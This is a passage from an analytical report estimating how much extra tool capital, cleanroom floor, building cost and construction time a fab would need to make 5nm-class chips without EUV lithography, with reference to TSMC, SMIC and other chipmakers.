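Toolmakers rarely publish the price of an etcher or a cleaning machine, so the estimate for the other tools starts from the cost of a whole fab. Patel and Ahmad (2022) estimate in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* that equipment makes up about 80% of a fab's initial cost. The reference case with EUV, scaled up from Fab 18, costs about $20 billion, of which about $16 billion is for equipment.

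Patel and colleagues put lithography at about 30% of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer. If scanners make up the same share of tool capital, they cost $4.8 billion and all other tools $11.2 billion. Lithography's share of wafer cost may differ from its share of tool capital, but ASML's prices suggest that the split is about right. Half of the $4.8 billion buys the nine EUV scanners, and the other half buys 27 immersion scanners, enough for 48 exposures per wafer. Older types of scanner can expose the remaining layers, about 20 coarser ones. ASML's 248 nm machines, for example, sell for about €13 million each.

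The other tools do not all get busier when the number of exposures rises. Implanters, furnaces, and the machines that fill trenches with metal and polish the surface have about the same work whichever way the fab prints the pattern. Tracks, etchers, cleaning tools and measuring instruments have more. For SAQP and repeated litho-etch layers in equal numbers, the step counts in the previous section give these totals per wafer:

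| Step | With EUV | Without EUV | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coating, exposure and development | 81 | 117 | 44% |
| Measurement | 81 | 129 | 59% |
| Cleaning | 81 | 135 | 67% |
| Etching | 81 | 147 | 81% |
| Spacer deposition | 0 | 12 | new |

The mix gives 117 exposures, compared with 115 in the reference case. The baseline is simplified to one clean, one etch and one measurement per exposure, and a higher baseline would make the percentages smaller.

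The average increase over the first four rows is about 63%. If half of the $11.2 billion is spent on tools of these kinds, and their number rises by 60%, the fab spends another $3.4 billion. The one-half share is an assumption; a third would give $2.2 billion and two thirds $4.5 billion, so this unknown matters more than anything in the scanner calculation.

Deposition could also cost more than the table suggests, because the table includes only the spacers. Patel, Cozma and Ahmad (2023) explain in *EUV Requirements Halved?* that a litho-etch cycle can take dozens of steps, including depositing hard masks and several layers under the resist. Each added exposure may need its own set of these films. The track can apply some of them, but others need a separate deposition tool.

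### Two outside estimates

Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, estimates that one EUV litho-etch loop has a capital cost of about $350 million for every 100,000 wafer starts a month and a manufacturing cost of about $70 per wafer. It gave these figures in 2023 when it launched Sculpta, a machine that stretches printed features in one direction so that a fab can skip a second EUV exposure. It said that using Sculpta for one layer would save a fab $250 million of the $350 million, so it had a commercial reason to make the loop look expensive. Patel and colleagues, who reported the estimate, said that their own numbers differed.

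The $350 million estimate is also for EUV loops, so multiplying it by the 34 added exposures gives a total of $11.9 billion that includes the price of an EUV scanner for every immersion exposure. In 2023 an EUV scanner cost nearly $170 million. At 160 wafers an hour and 85% availability, one scanner could just about handle a single exposure on 100,000 wafers a month. The scanner therefore accounts for about half of the $350 million, leaving about $175 million for the rest of the loop.

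An immersion loop with the same supporting tools would cost about $225 million, of which only about $50 million is for the scanner. Replacing 12 EUV loops with 46 immersion loops then costs

**46 × $225 million − 12 × $350 million ≈ $6.2 billion**

This is well above the combined estimate of $3.3 billion for scanners and other tools, and it is probably too high. At $175 million per loop, the supporting tools for all 81 exposures in the EUV process would cost $14 billion. That is more than the $11.2 billion available for every non-scanner tool in the fab, including those not used for patterning. EUV loops may need better tools than average, and prices have risen since TSMC announced its plan in 2018. Even so, the figure is more useful as an upper limit than as an average.

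A different method gives a lower total. In their 2023 article on China, Patel and colleagues estimate that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60% and overall processing costs by about 20%, before counting any loss of yield. If tool capital also rose by 20%, the increase would be $3.2 billion.

That is almost the same total, but nearly all of their increase comes from lithography. Lithography is 30% of the cost, so a rise of 55% to 60% in it adds 17% to 18% to the total, and the EUV savings do not cancel this. Slower scanners explain only part of the disagreement. Even 39 immersion scanners would raise the scanner bill by 22%, from $4.8 billion to $5.9 billion. Their "lithography" probably includes resist, masks and work in the tracks, all of which increase with every exposure. It might also include some steps the calculation above assigns to other tools.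 For the scanners alone, ASML's prices are better evidence, and they support the claim that the savings cover most or all of the bill.

### Why tool counts rise faster than passes

The capacity formula gives the smallest number of tools that can do the work. A fab that bought exactly that number would have wafers piling up in front of every machine, because wafers arrive unevenly and machines break down. For a single tool with random arrivals and variable processing times, queueing theory gives a simple average:

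**time at a step = processing time ÷ (1 − utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of its available time that a tool spends working. At 80% utilisation, a 20-minute job takes 100 minutes on average, including the wait. It takes 200 minutes at 90% and 400 minutes at 95%.

Suppose a fab runs its patterning tools at 85% utilisation and buys 42% more of them to handle 42% more passes. Utilisation stays at 85%, so each pass takes as long as before, but every wafer goes through 42% more passes. To get wafers out as quickly as the EUV fab does, this fab would have to shorten each pass by 30%. By the formula, utilisation would have to fall to 79%. That takes a further 8% increase in tools, which brings the total increase to 53%.

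In practice, the fab would probably accept part of the delay. Several identical tools usually share a queue, which shortens the wait, and extra tools cannot reduce the time spent on processing and transport.

The delay also adds costs because more wafers are in process at once. By Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time they stay. The reference fab starts about 3,333 wafers a day. If each pass takes a day, a wafer spends 81 days in the fab with EUV and 115 without, both within the two to four months that IEEE gives as normal. The number of wafers in process then rises from about 270,000 to 383,000. The extra 113,000 wafers fill more than 4,500 standard 25-wafer carriers, which the fab has to buy, move and store. If the fab has spent an average of $5,000 processing each wafer, the extra wafers also tie up more than $550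 million.

Longer cycle times also slow process improvement, because engineers often have to wait for finished wafers to find out whether a change has worked. An 81-day cycle allows about 4.5 consecutive trials a year, and a 115-day cycle about 3.2. The delay would matter most for a fab with a new process and poor yields. ASML uses a similar argument to sell its newest EUV scanners, claiming that fewer exposures per layer shorten cycle times and reduce defects, but it does not say by how much.

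More exposures also mean more repeated work. After developing the resist, the fab measures overlay, which is how accurately the scanner placed one pattern on top of another. If the pattern is too far off, the fab strips the resist and repeats the coating and exposure. It has to do this before etching, because a misplaced pattern can't be corrected once it is etched into the wafer.

A split layer leaves less room for error, so the fab will probably have to repeat a larger share of its exposures as well as make more of them. If the repeated share rose from 2% with EUV to 4% without it, the scanners would make about 83 exposures per wafer with EUV and 120 without, an increase of 45% instead of 42%.

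ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists an overlay error of 2.5 nm between two machines of that model, about 15% of a 16 nm gap like those in the lowest metal layer of SMIC's N+3. ASML markets this model for layers "just above the most sensitive transistor layers". According to Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*, the NXT:2050i is slower but reduces the error to 1 nm. ASML has since improved both speed and accuracy, and its *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* describes the most recent model as 5% faster than its predecessor, with 15% better overlay. Even so, Patel and colleagues judge the older 1980i series accurate enough to make 5nm-class chips with acceptable yields.

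A fab with less accurate scanners can send each wafer back to the same scanner for every exposure of a layer. The scanner tends to repeat its own errors, so the patterns line up better. But the wafer then has to wait for that scanner even when another is free, which lengthens the queues again.

### Slower or less reliable Chinese tools

Every estimate so far assumes that the tools perform like the foreign ones in TSMC's fabs, but Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy domestic equipment. At a trade fair in March 2026, the toolmaker AMEC presented equipment for logic chips at 5nm and below, and Naura, the country's largest toolmaker, showed a wider range after investing in Kingsemi, which makes tracks (TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026)). Thirteen Chinese industry executives have proposed building and testing 7nm production lines with only domestic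 equipment by 2030. Nikkei, which TrendForce cites, still sees a notable gap between Chinese and foreign companies in lithography and other equipment.

A product launch does not show how many wafers a machine finishes in a month, but the capacity formula gives the number of extra machines a fab would need to make up for a shortfall. If a Chinese etcher processes 80% as many wafers an hour as a foreign one and is available 80% of the time instead of 90%, it finishes 71% as many wafers, so the fab needs 141 Chinese etchers for every 100 foreign ones.

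This penalty multiplies the one for going without EUV. Etching work rises by 81% without EUV, and each unit of work takes 41% more machines, so the fab needs about 2.5 times as many etchers as a fab with EUV and foreign tools. Long breakdowns add to the problem, because more wafers pile up behind a tool that stops for two days at a time than behind one that stops for an hour at a time, even if both are available for the same share of the time.

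Capital cost does not have to rise as fast as the number of machines. If the Chinese etcher costs 29% less than the foreign one, the fab pays the same for the same capacity, but it still needs space for the extra machines.

A fab with less advanced scanners would need more of them. Raaijmakers reports that the immersion scanner ASML introduced in 2010 processed 175 wafers an hour with an overlay error of 3 nm. If a Chinese manufacturer made scanners that matched that model and were as reliable as ASML's latest ones, the reference case would need 44 extra scanners instead of 26. An error of 3 nm would also take up almost a fifth of a 16 nm gap, so the fab would have to repeat more exposures or use these scanners only for less demanding layers.

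### Low, central and high estimates

The three estimates below keep the reference case's 115 exposures and ASML's 2025 prices. They differ in how fast the scanners run, how much of the other equipment is for patterning, and how much spare capacity the fab buys.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners added | 26, $2.3bn | 26, $2.3bn | 39, $3.5bn |
| EUV scanners avoided | 11, −$3.0bn | 9, −$2.4bn | 9, −$2.4bn |
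| Share of other tools used for patterning | one third | one half | two thirds |
| Increase in those tools | 42%, $1.6bn | 60%, $3.4bn | 81%, $6.0bn |
| Spare capacity for queues and rework | none | 5%, $0.6bn | 10%, $1.7bn |
| **Extra tool capital, rounded** | **$1bn** | **$4bn** | **$9bn** |

The extra tools therefore add about 25%, or $4 billion, to the $16 billion that the EUV fab spends on equipment, with a range of roughly 6% to 55%. The central figure lies between the $3.2 billion implied by Patel and colleagues' cost estimate and the $6.2 billion derived from Applied Materials' figure. The low estimate is unlikely because it assumes that the fab has no spare capacity and that etching increases no faster than exposure. The high estimate is also unlikely because it combines several pessimistic assumptions, but a fab with slow scanners could come close to it.

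The central estimate takes the cost of non-scanner tools from TSMC's 2018 plan, but the company's later figure per phase was 40% higher. If those tools now cost 40% more, the central estimate rises to a little over $5 billion. The table also leaves out any penalty for domestic equipment. If Chinese machines with the assumed shortfall made up half of the non-scanner tools and each cost as much as a foreign one, they would add about $3 billion to the central estimate.

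## How much more cleanroom the extra tools need

Extra tools need more cleanroom, which is expensive and slow to build. Scaling from TSMC's Fab 18 gives the reference case about 190,000 m² of cleanroom with EUV. Without EUV, it needs roughly 57,000 to 80,000 m² more. One phase of Fab 18 has 58,000 m², so the chipmaker would have to build the equivalent of one to one and a half extra phases.

### What fills a cleanroom

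Production takes place on only one floor of a fab. Intel's fabs have four levels, three of which support the cleanroom, according to the company's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Fans above the cleanroom supply filtered air. The level below, called the sub-fab, holds pumps, power supplies and other support equipment. A typical Intel fab has 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment.

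The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Factory Integration* (2005), a planning document for the chip industry, defines cleanroom area as the floor that holds process and measuring equipment. This excludes the sub-fab, the support floor beneath the cleanroom. It forecasts 0.75 to 1 m² of sub-fab for each square metre of cleanroom. At that ratio, 57,000 m² of extra cleanroom needs another 43,000 to 57,000 m² of sub-fab.

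Each tool needs more floor space than its own footprint. Technicians need room to open its panels and pull out parts, and wafer carriers need an aisle at the front, where the tool loads them. Storage cabinets called stockers also take up floor space. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, gave the example of a 40,000 m² cleanroom with 2,000 process tools (Semiconductor Digest), which works out to 20 m² per tool, including all of this extra space.

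Vehicles on ceiling tracks carry the wafers between tools. By the step counts in the previous section, each wafer makes 216 more tool visits without EUV. With 25 wafers to a carrier, the reference case would need about 1,200 more carrier moves an hour. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors planned for a peak of 5,000 moves an hour in a fab with 40,000 wafer starts a month, equivalent to 12,500 moves an hour at 100,000 starts. The extra traffic is about a tenth of that, so it needs more vehicles but probably not a different layout. A fab can store the extra carriers waiting between steps under the ceiling tracks, so they need not take up much floor space.

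Part of the added floor has to meet a stricter vibration limit, because a fab without EUV needs more scanners and measuring tools, among other machines. The roadmap allowed floor vibration of 50 micrometres a second in ordinary areas but only 6.25 in lithography and measurement areas.

### The floor for 100,000 wafers a month

TSMC's plan for the first three phases of Fab 18 gives a yardstick for floor area:

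**160,000 m² ÷ 83,000 wafer starts a month ≈ 1.9 m² per monthly wafer start**

This is the ratio behind the 190,000 m² for the reference case. TSMC's later figure for floor area gives 2.1 m² per start.

Both ratios depend on a capacity that TSMC gave only as a minimum. If the three phases make the rumoured 150,000 wafers a month, the ratio falls to 1.1 m² and the reference case needs only 107,000 m².

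TSMC's cleanrooms also seem to hold surprisingly few tools for their size compared with Exyte's example. Exyte's fab costs more than $20 billion, of which about $15 billion would be for tools, or $7.5 million per tool. At that price, the $16 billion of tools in the reference case would be about 2,100 machines, with 90 m² of cleanroom each. Even if tools cost a third less when TSMC drew up its plan, each would have 60 m², three times the space in Exyte's example.

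TSMC may be counting clean floors that hold no process tools, or it may have left room for later expansion. It has not published its definition of cleanroom area, and definitions can change the figure considerably. The roadmap set a target of 0.34 m² per monthly start for fabs with few different products, but it also describes a 200 by 80 metre fab for 20,000 wafer starts, which works out at 0.8 m².

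The 1.9 m² figure is therefore most useful for comparing TSMC fabs, and less reliable as a measure of the minimum floor area the tools need.

### How much of the floor has to grow

The simplest estimate scales the whole cleanroom in proportion to the mask count, so a 42% rise adds 80,000 m² to the reference case, for a total of 270,000 m². This includes extra space for implanters, furnaces and polishing machines, even though their workload barely changes.

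A better estimate increases only the patterning tools and the space around them. In the central cost estimate, these tools account for half of non-scanner equipment spending, and their number rises by 60%. If they also take up half of the floor, the fab needs 30% more cleanroom, or 57,000 m². The central cost estimate also includes 5% spare tools, which would add about 8,000 m².

Replacing the EUV scanners with immersion scanners would barely change the space needed. If each EUV scanner occupies 200 m², ten times the average in Exyte's example, removing nine would free 1,800 m². The 26 immersion scanners that replace them, at 100 m² each with their tracks, would take up 2,600 m². The net increase is 800 m², less than half a percent of the cleanroom.

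The share of floor used for patterning matters far more, but chipmakers do not publish it. It can also differ from patterning's share of cost, since an expensive measuring instrument may take up less floor than a cheap cleaning bench. The table applies the assumptions from the cost estimates to 190,000 m² of cleanroom and excludes spare tools.

| What grows | Increase in cleanroom | Extra area |
|---|---|---|
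| One third of the floor, by 42% | 14% | 27,000 m² |
| Half of the floor, by 60% | 30% | 57,000 m² |
| All of the floor, by 42% | 42% | 80,000 m² |
| Two thirds of the floor, by 81% | 54% | 103,000 m² |

The space needed could exceed 80,000 m², because etching increases faster than the mask count. However, the last row is calculated with the number of every type of patterning tool growing as fast as the number of etchers, which overstates the need for tracks and measuring instruments.

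Estimating from the number of tools instead gives a much smaller area. The central cost estimate includes about $4 billion of extra non-scanner tools. Tools in Exyte's example average $7.5 million each, but scanners raise that average, so $5 million is a more likely price for the others. At that price the fab would buy 800 more tools, which would need 16,000 m² at 20 m² each.

The proportional increase is much the same. By the same method, all the tools in the EUV fab would need about 46,000 m², so an extra 16,000 m² is an increase of 35%. Both calculations start from the same list of extra tools, so their agreement is not independent evidence. It does show that most of the difference between the two estimates in square metres comes from how much cleanroom the EUV fab needs before the extra tools are added. A chipmaker that packs its tools as tightly as in Exyte's example could fit the extra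 tools into less than a third of a TSMC phase.

Domestic tools would add to the total even if they were cheap. If half the tools were as slow and unreliable as the Chinese etcher in the previous section, the fab would need about 20% more machines. In a fab with 247,000 m² of floor, the extra machines would take up roughly another 50,000 m², almost as much as the extra space needed to go without EUV.

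### Floor per wafer at older processes

TSMC has made several generations of chips, each needing more steps than the last, so its older fabs can be used to check whether floor area rises with the number of steps. TSMC (2010) planned 104,000 m² of cleanroom for Fab 15, near Taichung, to make over 100,000 wafers a month on 40nm and 28nm processes. That is about 1.0 m² per monthly wafer start, a little over half the figure for Fab 18.

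| Fab | Process | Cleanroom | Wafers a month | m² per monthly start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USJC, Mie, Japan | 90nm to 40nm | 47,000 m² | 39,800 | 1.2 |
| TSMC Fab 15, 2010 plan | 40nm and 28nm | 104,000 m² | over 100,000 | 1.0 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan | 28nm to 12nm | over 44,600 m² | 40,000–50,000 | 0.9–1.1 |
| TSMC Fab 18, phases 1–3 | 5nm | over 160,000 m² | over 83,000 | 1.9 |

The floor area in the Kumamoto row comes from SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024). The capacity is a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, quoted in I-Connect007's *TSMC's Kumamoto Plant (JASM) Grand Opening Poised to Shape Japan's Semiconductor Landscape*. The figures for the oldest fab come from its operator, USJC, the Japanese subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC.

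Fab 18 has about 1.85 times as much floor area per wafer as Fab 15. If floor area grew in proportion to mask count, and N5 has 81 masks, the processes in Fab 15 would have about 44. That is plausible, since analysts' figures imply 54 to 60 masks at 16nm. The roadmap had already noted in 2005 that new process steps were enlarging cleanrooms faster than output was growing.

USJC's fab is an exception, with more floor per wafer than Fab 15 despite its older and simpler processes. It consists of two smaller buildings from 2005 and 2007, and a small fab must give proportionally more space to tools it cannot keep busy. Differences between fabs can therefore shift the ratio by 10% or 20% without any change in the number of steps.

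TSMC has published areas for the generations on either side of 5nm, but not the matching capacity in wafers a month. TSMC (2012) gave 87,000 m² for two 20nm phases of Fab 14, and a company statement on SemiWiki gives 280,000 m² for five 2nm phases of Fab 22. The trend within TSMC therefore rests on two plans that give both figures, eight years apart. They fit an increase in proportion to mask count, but also a somewhat smaller one.

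### What memory makers lost when they added steps

A fab that changes its process but keeps the same building is a stricter test. If each wafer then needs more tool time, the fab has to fit more tools onto the same floor or start fewer wafers. In a full building, using 30% more floor space per wafer reduces capacity by 23%, and using 42% more reduces it by 30%.

Makers of NAND flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, are going through this now. They increase a chip's capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells, and taller stacks take longer to deposit and etch. Lam Research, an American maker of deposition and etch tools, expects the industry's installed NAND wafer capacity to be more than 20% below its earlier peak by the end of 2026, according to its chief executive, Tim Archer, in AlphaStreet's *Lam Research Corporation Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Archer also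 said that converting existing capacity to more than 200 layers would cost about $40 billion, most of which he expected chipmakers to spend before the end of 2027.

The 20% includes losses unrelated to extra steps. TrendForce reports that Samsung is closing its last line for 2D NAND, the older kind with a single layer of cells. Samsung is also moving NAND capacity to DRAM, the working memory of computers, according to *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026), a list of chipmakers' expansion projects. By contrast, its Xi'an plant, which accounts for about 40% of its NAND output, is converting 128-layer lines to more than 200 layers. TrendForce does not report how many wafer starts the plant loses in the conversion.

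Lam did not divide the total between these causes. If conversions caused all of a 20% loss in buildings that stayed full, floor space per wafer would have risen by 25%. If closures and transfers to DRAM caused half the loss, the remaining lines would have fallen from 90% of the old capacity to 80%, and floor space per wafer would have risen by 12.5%.

That is less than the 30% to 42% estimated for a logic fab without EUV, but NAND makers mostly need longer deposition and etching, while the logic fab also needs more exposures, cleans and measurements. Memory makers can raise the output of older tools with upgrades, and some have spare cleanroom space. TrendForce's *NAND Supply Outlook* attributes their current growth mainly to process transitions and to filling cleanrooms they have already built. The NAND figures support the direction of the estimate but cannot be used to tell whether 30%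 or 42% is closer.

Floor space limits memory output when demand is high. According to TrendForce, quoted in I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026*, DRAM makers have so little free cleanroom space that only Samsung and SK Hynix could expand their lines even slightly in 2026. Archer likewise said Lam's customers were trying to get more output from fabs short of space.

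### The floor that Chinese chipmakers already have

SMIC generally gives wafers a month and investment in its plans for new fabs, so floor area is difficult to compare directly. The South China Morning Post reported a construction area of 69,410 m² for its Shenzhen plant, but this is for supporting facilities, not the cleanroom. The plant was to make 40,000 wafers a month at 28nm or older processes, but Evertiq's *China is beefing up its wafer capacity* lists 100,000 for SMIC's Shenzhen site, so the capacity is also uncertain.

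The ratio from Fab 15 gives a rough estimate of the cleanroom area in such plants. SMIC planned 100,000 wafers a month at Lingang, near Shanghai, for processes of 28nm and above (AnandTech's *China's SMIC To Build a GigaFab for $8.87B*). It planned the same capacity for its Jingcheng fab in Beijing (South China Morning Post) and its Xiqing site in Tianjin (Evertiq). At 1.04 m² per monthly wafer start, each of the three would have about 104,000 m² of cleanroom, and the Shenzhen plant, at 40,000 wafers a month, would have about 42,000 m². The total is roughly 350,000 m².

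The reference case without EUV needs 247,000 to 270,000 m², or 70% to 77% of the area SMIC has planned. SMIC thus appears to have planned enough floor space for the reference case, but intended it for other chips. The estimate assumes that SMIC builds as spaciously as TSMC and completes every site at its planned size.

Evertiq also lists a smaller SMIC fab in Shanghai, SN2, with a planned capacity of 35,000 wafers a month. By the same measure, making that many 5nm-class wafers there would require 86,000 to 95,000 m² of cleanroom without EUV, or about 67,000 m² with it.

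### Converting a 28nm line

A chipmaker short of cleanroom space can remove an older line and use the floor for advanced chips. A 28nm line is a reasonable candidate because it already has immersion scanners, and the building is easier to reuse if the advanced chips are made without EUV. EUV machines need more space, particularly height, so they tend to go into new buildings, according to an article quoted on SemiWiki.

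Some of the other tools can stay as well. The roadmap's target was for more than 90% of tools to remain useful from one process generation to the next. But a jump from 28nm to a 5nm-class process spans several generations, and the chipmaker would have to replace tools that are not accurate enough for the finest layers.

The main cost is in output. Suppose SMIC converts a plant with 104,000 m² of cleanroom that starts 100,000 wafers a month at 28nm. A 5nm-class process needs 1.9 m² per start with EUV, and 2.5 to 2.7 m² without it. The converted plant could start:

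| Process in the same cleanroom | Wafer starts a month |
|---|---|
| 28nm | 100,000 |
| 5nm-class with EUV | 55,000 |
| 5nm-class without EUV | 39,000–42,000 |

Each advanced wafer therefore displaces about two and a half mature ones. More than half of that loss would occur even with EUV, because a 5nm-class process needs more steps than a 28nm one. The lack of EUV reduces the plant's output by another 13,000 to 16,000 advanced wafers a month.

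If SMIC got all the floor space for the reference case this way, it would give up 240,000 to 260,000 mature wafer starts a month. If Fab 18's real capacity is 150,000 wafers a month, the trade is much better, because the converted plant could start 69,000 to 75,000 advanced wafers a month, each displacing only about one and a half mature ones.

The displaced wafers also have buyers. SMIC planned to make display drivers, image sensors and power-management chips in Shenzhen, and carmakers use many chips from mature processes. SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity in mid-2026, so it could not move much of this work to its other lines. It would have to turn customers away or build mature capacity at another site, which would then need the cleanroom space instead.

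A conversion also interrupts production. The fab has to clear each area, change the pipes and cables underneath, and install and test the new tools before it can process wafers there again. The roadmap allowed four weeks just to bring an installed lithography tool up to full throughput. SMIC could convert one bay at a time to keep the rest of the line running. But a wafer cannot skip a step, so removing the only tools for one step would stop the whole line.

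## What the building costs and how long it takes

The building to house the reference case's extra tools would cost about $2 billion, on top of roughly $4 billion for the tools. That is the price in Taiwan, and the price in China is probably similar. A new fab takes a little over two years to reach volume production, and even a finished, empty cleanroom needs well over a year of work before it ships many chips.

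### Where the money goes

Quartz (2026) puts the building at 20% to 30% of a plant's cost, which leaves 70% to 80% for tools. Close to two-thirds of the building's cost goes on services such as air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water, compared with less than 20% in a single-family house. These shares give the following split for the $20 billion reference case with EUV.

| Part of the fab | Share | Cost |
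|---|---|---|
| Production tools | 70–80% | $14–16bn |
| Air, exhaust and water systems | 13–20% | $2.7–4.0bn |
| Structure, cleanroom interior, offices | 7–10% | $1.3–2.0bn |
| Land (assumed price) | about 1% | $0.2bn |

Land adds little to the cost of a fab. The 42 hectares of TSMC's Fab 18 would cost $210 million at an assumed $500 per square metre, and fabs can be built on less land. According to Shanghai Dongzhou Asset Appraisal's *资产评估报告* (2025), a valuation of SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, two fabs, each with about 90,000 m² of floor space, share an 11-hectare site.

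A square metre of cleanroom is expensive because most of the floor area in a fab complex is not cleanroom. The design institute CEEDI describes a typical layout in its environmental filing for two Beijing fabs planned by the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Each fab has its cleanroom on the third of four main floors, and a separate site holds the boilers, chillers, chemical stores and wastewater plant. Even if the cleanrooms filled both third floors, they would cover 73,500 m² of the 594,000 m² total, or one eighth. The share is about a sixth at Fab 18 and a quarter at a Shanghai fab built for the chipmaker HLMC, which has 34,000 m² of cleanroom in 130,000 m² of buildings (Exyte's *Advanced Technology Facilities*).

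### The price of a square metre

Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz, quoted by Semiconductor Digest, puts the facility at $4 billion to $6 billion of a fab's total cost. For the 40,000 m² cleanroom in his example, that is $100,000 to $150,000 per square metre of cleanroom, including the floors and plant that support it.

Two projects by the American memory maker Micron suggest somewhat lower prices. Micron plans to spend about $24 billion over ten years on a fab in Singapore with 700,000 square feet (65,000 m²) of cleanroom. In January 2026, it agreed to buy a site in Taiwan with 300,000 square feet (28,000 m²) of finished cleanroom for $1.8 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive.

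| Fab | Building cost | Cleanroom | Cost per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte's example | $4–6bn | 40,000 m² | $100,000–150,000 |
| Micron, Singapore | 20–30% of $24bn | 65,000 m² | $74,000–111,000 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | $1.8bn for the site | 28,000 m² | $65,000 |
| CXMT, Beijing | 20–30% of 53.5bn yuan (about $8bn) | at most 73,500 m² | at least $22,000–32,000 |
| Reference case, scaled from Fab 18 | 20–30% of $20bn | 190,000 m² | $21,000–32,000 |

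The highest figure is about seven times the lowest. Regional prices explain only part of this, since Tongluo and Fab 18 are both in Taiwan, yet Tongluo costs two to three times as much per square metre. Much of the difference probably comes from TSMC's looser tool spacing or broader definition of cleanroom, which spreads the same building cost over more square metres. The CXMT figure is a minimum because part of the third floor is for research and other uses.

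### What the extra floor costs

A price per square metre therefore has to be multiplied by an area measured the same way. At TSMC's density, the reference case needs 57,000 to 80,000 m² of extra cleanroom, which costs $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion at $21,000 to $32,000 per square metre. At Exyte's density, it needs only about 16,000 m², which costs $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion at Exyte's price. Both methods give about $2 billion. Multiplying TSMC's area by Exyte's price would give $6 billion to $12 billion, more than the central estimate for the tools.

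The $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion range is based on TSMC's 2018 plan. If building costs have since risen by 40%, as TSMC's investment per phase did, the top of the range would now be $3.5 billion. Slow domestic tools could require another 50,000 m² of space, which would add $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion at 2018 prices.

The consultancy BCG found that each new generation of chips has historically added 5% to 15% to the number of mask layers, and it expects cleanrooms to grow as a result. Going without EUV adds 42% more mask layers within a single generation, an increase that would normally take two and a half to seven generations.

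A fab without EUV saves some money on its structure. BCG gives the example of preparing 10% to 25% of a fab for machines that are heavy and use a lot of power, such as EUV scanners, which may require reinforced steel trusses. BCG does not price the reinforcement, so the estimate leaves out this saving.

### Why Taiwan and China build faster

McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* compares the same 28nm fab, with a capacity of 400,000 wafers a year, in four places. Excluding tools, the fab costs at least twice as much to build in the United States or Europe as in Taiwan. The institute gives no separate building cost for mainland China, but it gives the same construction time for China and Taiwan. Blaschitz also ranks China close behind Taiwan in efficiency, so the Taiwanese cost is a reasonable substitute for the Chinese one.

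| | Taiwan | Mainland China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building cost, Taiwan = 1 (McKinsey) | 1 | not given | at least 2 | at least 2 |
| Start of construction to first production (McKinsey) | 12–16 months | 12–16 months | about 24 months | about 24 months |
| Permits and design to first production (Blaschitz) | about 20 months | not given | 38 months | 34 months |

The cost of building a fab in the United States is disputed, though the dispute has little bearing on China. TSMC says building there costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*. People familiar with fab construction say it costs less than twice as much (Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*). TSMC's experience in Arizona may be worse than average, because companies lose much of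 their advantage when they build a first major plant in an unfamiliar region, according to BCG.

McKinsey attributes faster construction in Asia largely to longer working hours and lighter regulation. Stricter rules in the West can require designs that cost more and take longer to build. Permits account for less of the gap because companies can apply for them during construction.

Working hours can make a large difference to how long a fab takes to build. Blaschitz says a big fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour. A crew of 7,000 would need 20 months to complete 35 million hours if each person worked 250 hours a month, and more than 29 months at 170 hours. On these assumptions, shorter hours would account for about half of the gap in construction time between Taiwan and the United States.

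Experience also saves time. Blaschitz says Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing shows, because the builders do the same work every day. Chinese chipmakers repeat their designs too. CXMT's two fab buildings have the same height and number of floors, and differ in area by about 5%. The two at SMIC's Beijing subsidiary differ by about 1%.

Utilities can also be installed quickly. SMIC's newer Beijing site, Jingcheng, received environmental approval for the power lines and equipment of its 110-kilovolt substation on 24 March 2022. By October, inspectors were preparing the completion survey (CEEDI, *2021 BJ Fab3-P1 厂房建设项目 110kV 电站外电源及电力系统工程建设项目竣工环境保护验收调查报告表*, 2022).

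### From groundbreaking to volume production

Builders first lay the foundations and put up the shell, then install the air, water, gas and electrical systems. Before any tools arrive, they run the filters and count the particles in the air to certify the cleanroom. The HLMC fab has areas of class 100 and class 1,000, which allow up to 100 and 1,000 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic foot of air. The air inside the tools and wafer carriers is even cleaner.

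Tool move-in follows. Each process tool needs an average of 50 connections to power, gases, water, exhaust and other systems, according to Blaschitz. If the reference case needs 800 extra tools, it also needs 40,000 extra connections. Engineers then qualify each tool by checking that it meets its specification, and the whole process by running test wafers from start to finish. Output rises slowly after that, as more tools come into use and fewer chips fail.

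Yandong Microelectronics' 300 mm line in Beijing is one of the better-documented Chinese projects. It cost 7.5 billion yuan, has a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month and uses Chinese tools. It makes specialised chips, not advanced processors. Its dates below come from the company's environmental completion report for the project, *基于成套国产装备的特色工艺 12 吋集成电路生产线项目竣工环境保护验收意见*. Those for the first phase of Fab 18 come from TSMC's plan and the reported start of production.

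| | TSMC Fab 18, phase 1 | Yandong, Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | new site | existing building |
| Work begins | January 2018 | June 2022 |
| Tool move-in | first quarter of 2019 (planned) | not given |
| Project complete | not given | July 2024 |
| Trial running | not given | January 2025 |
| Volume production | second quarter of 2020 | not given |
| Total time | 27–29 months to volume production | 31 months to trial running |

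Yandong Microelectronics took longer to reach trial running than TSMC took to reach volume production, even though Yandong already had a building. Its *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2021) had allowed 43 months, from December 2021 to July 2025. The company started six months late but still finished a year ahead of that schedule. Its reliance on domestic tools may explain some of the time it took, though its filings do not give a reason.

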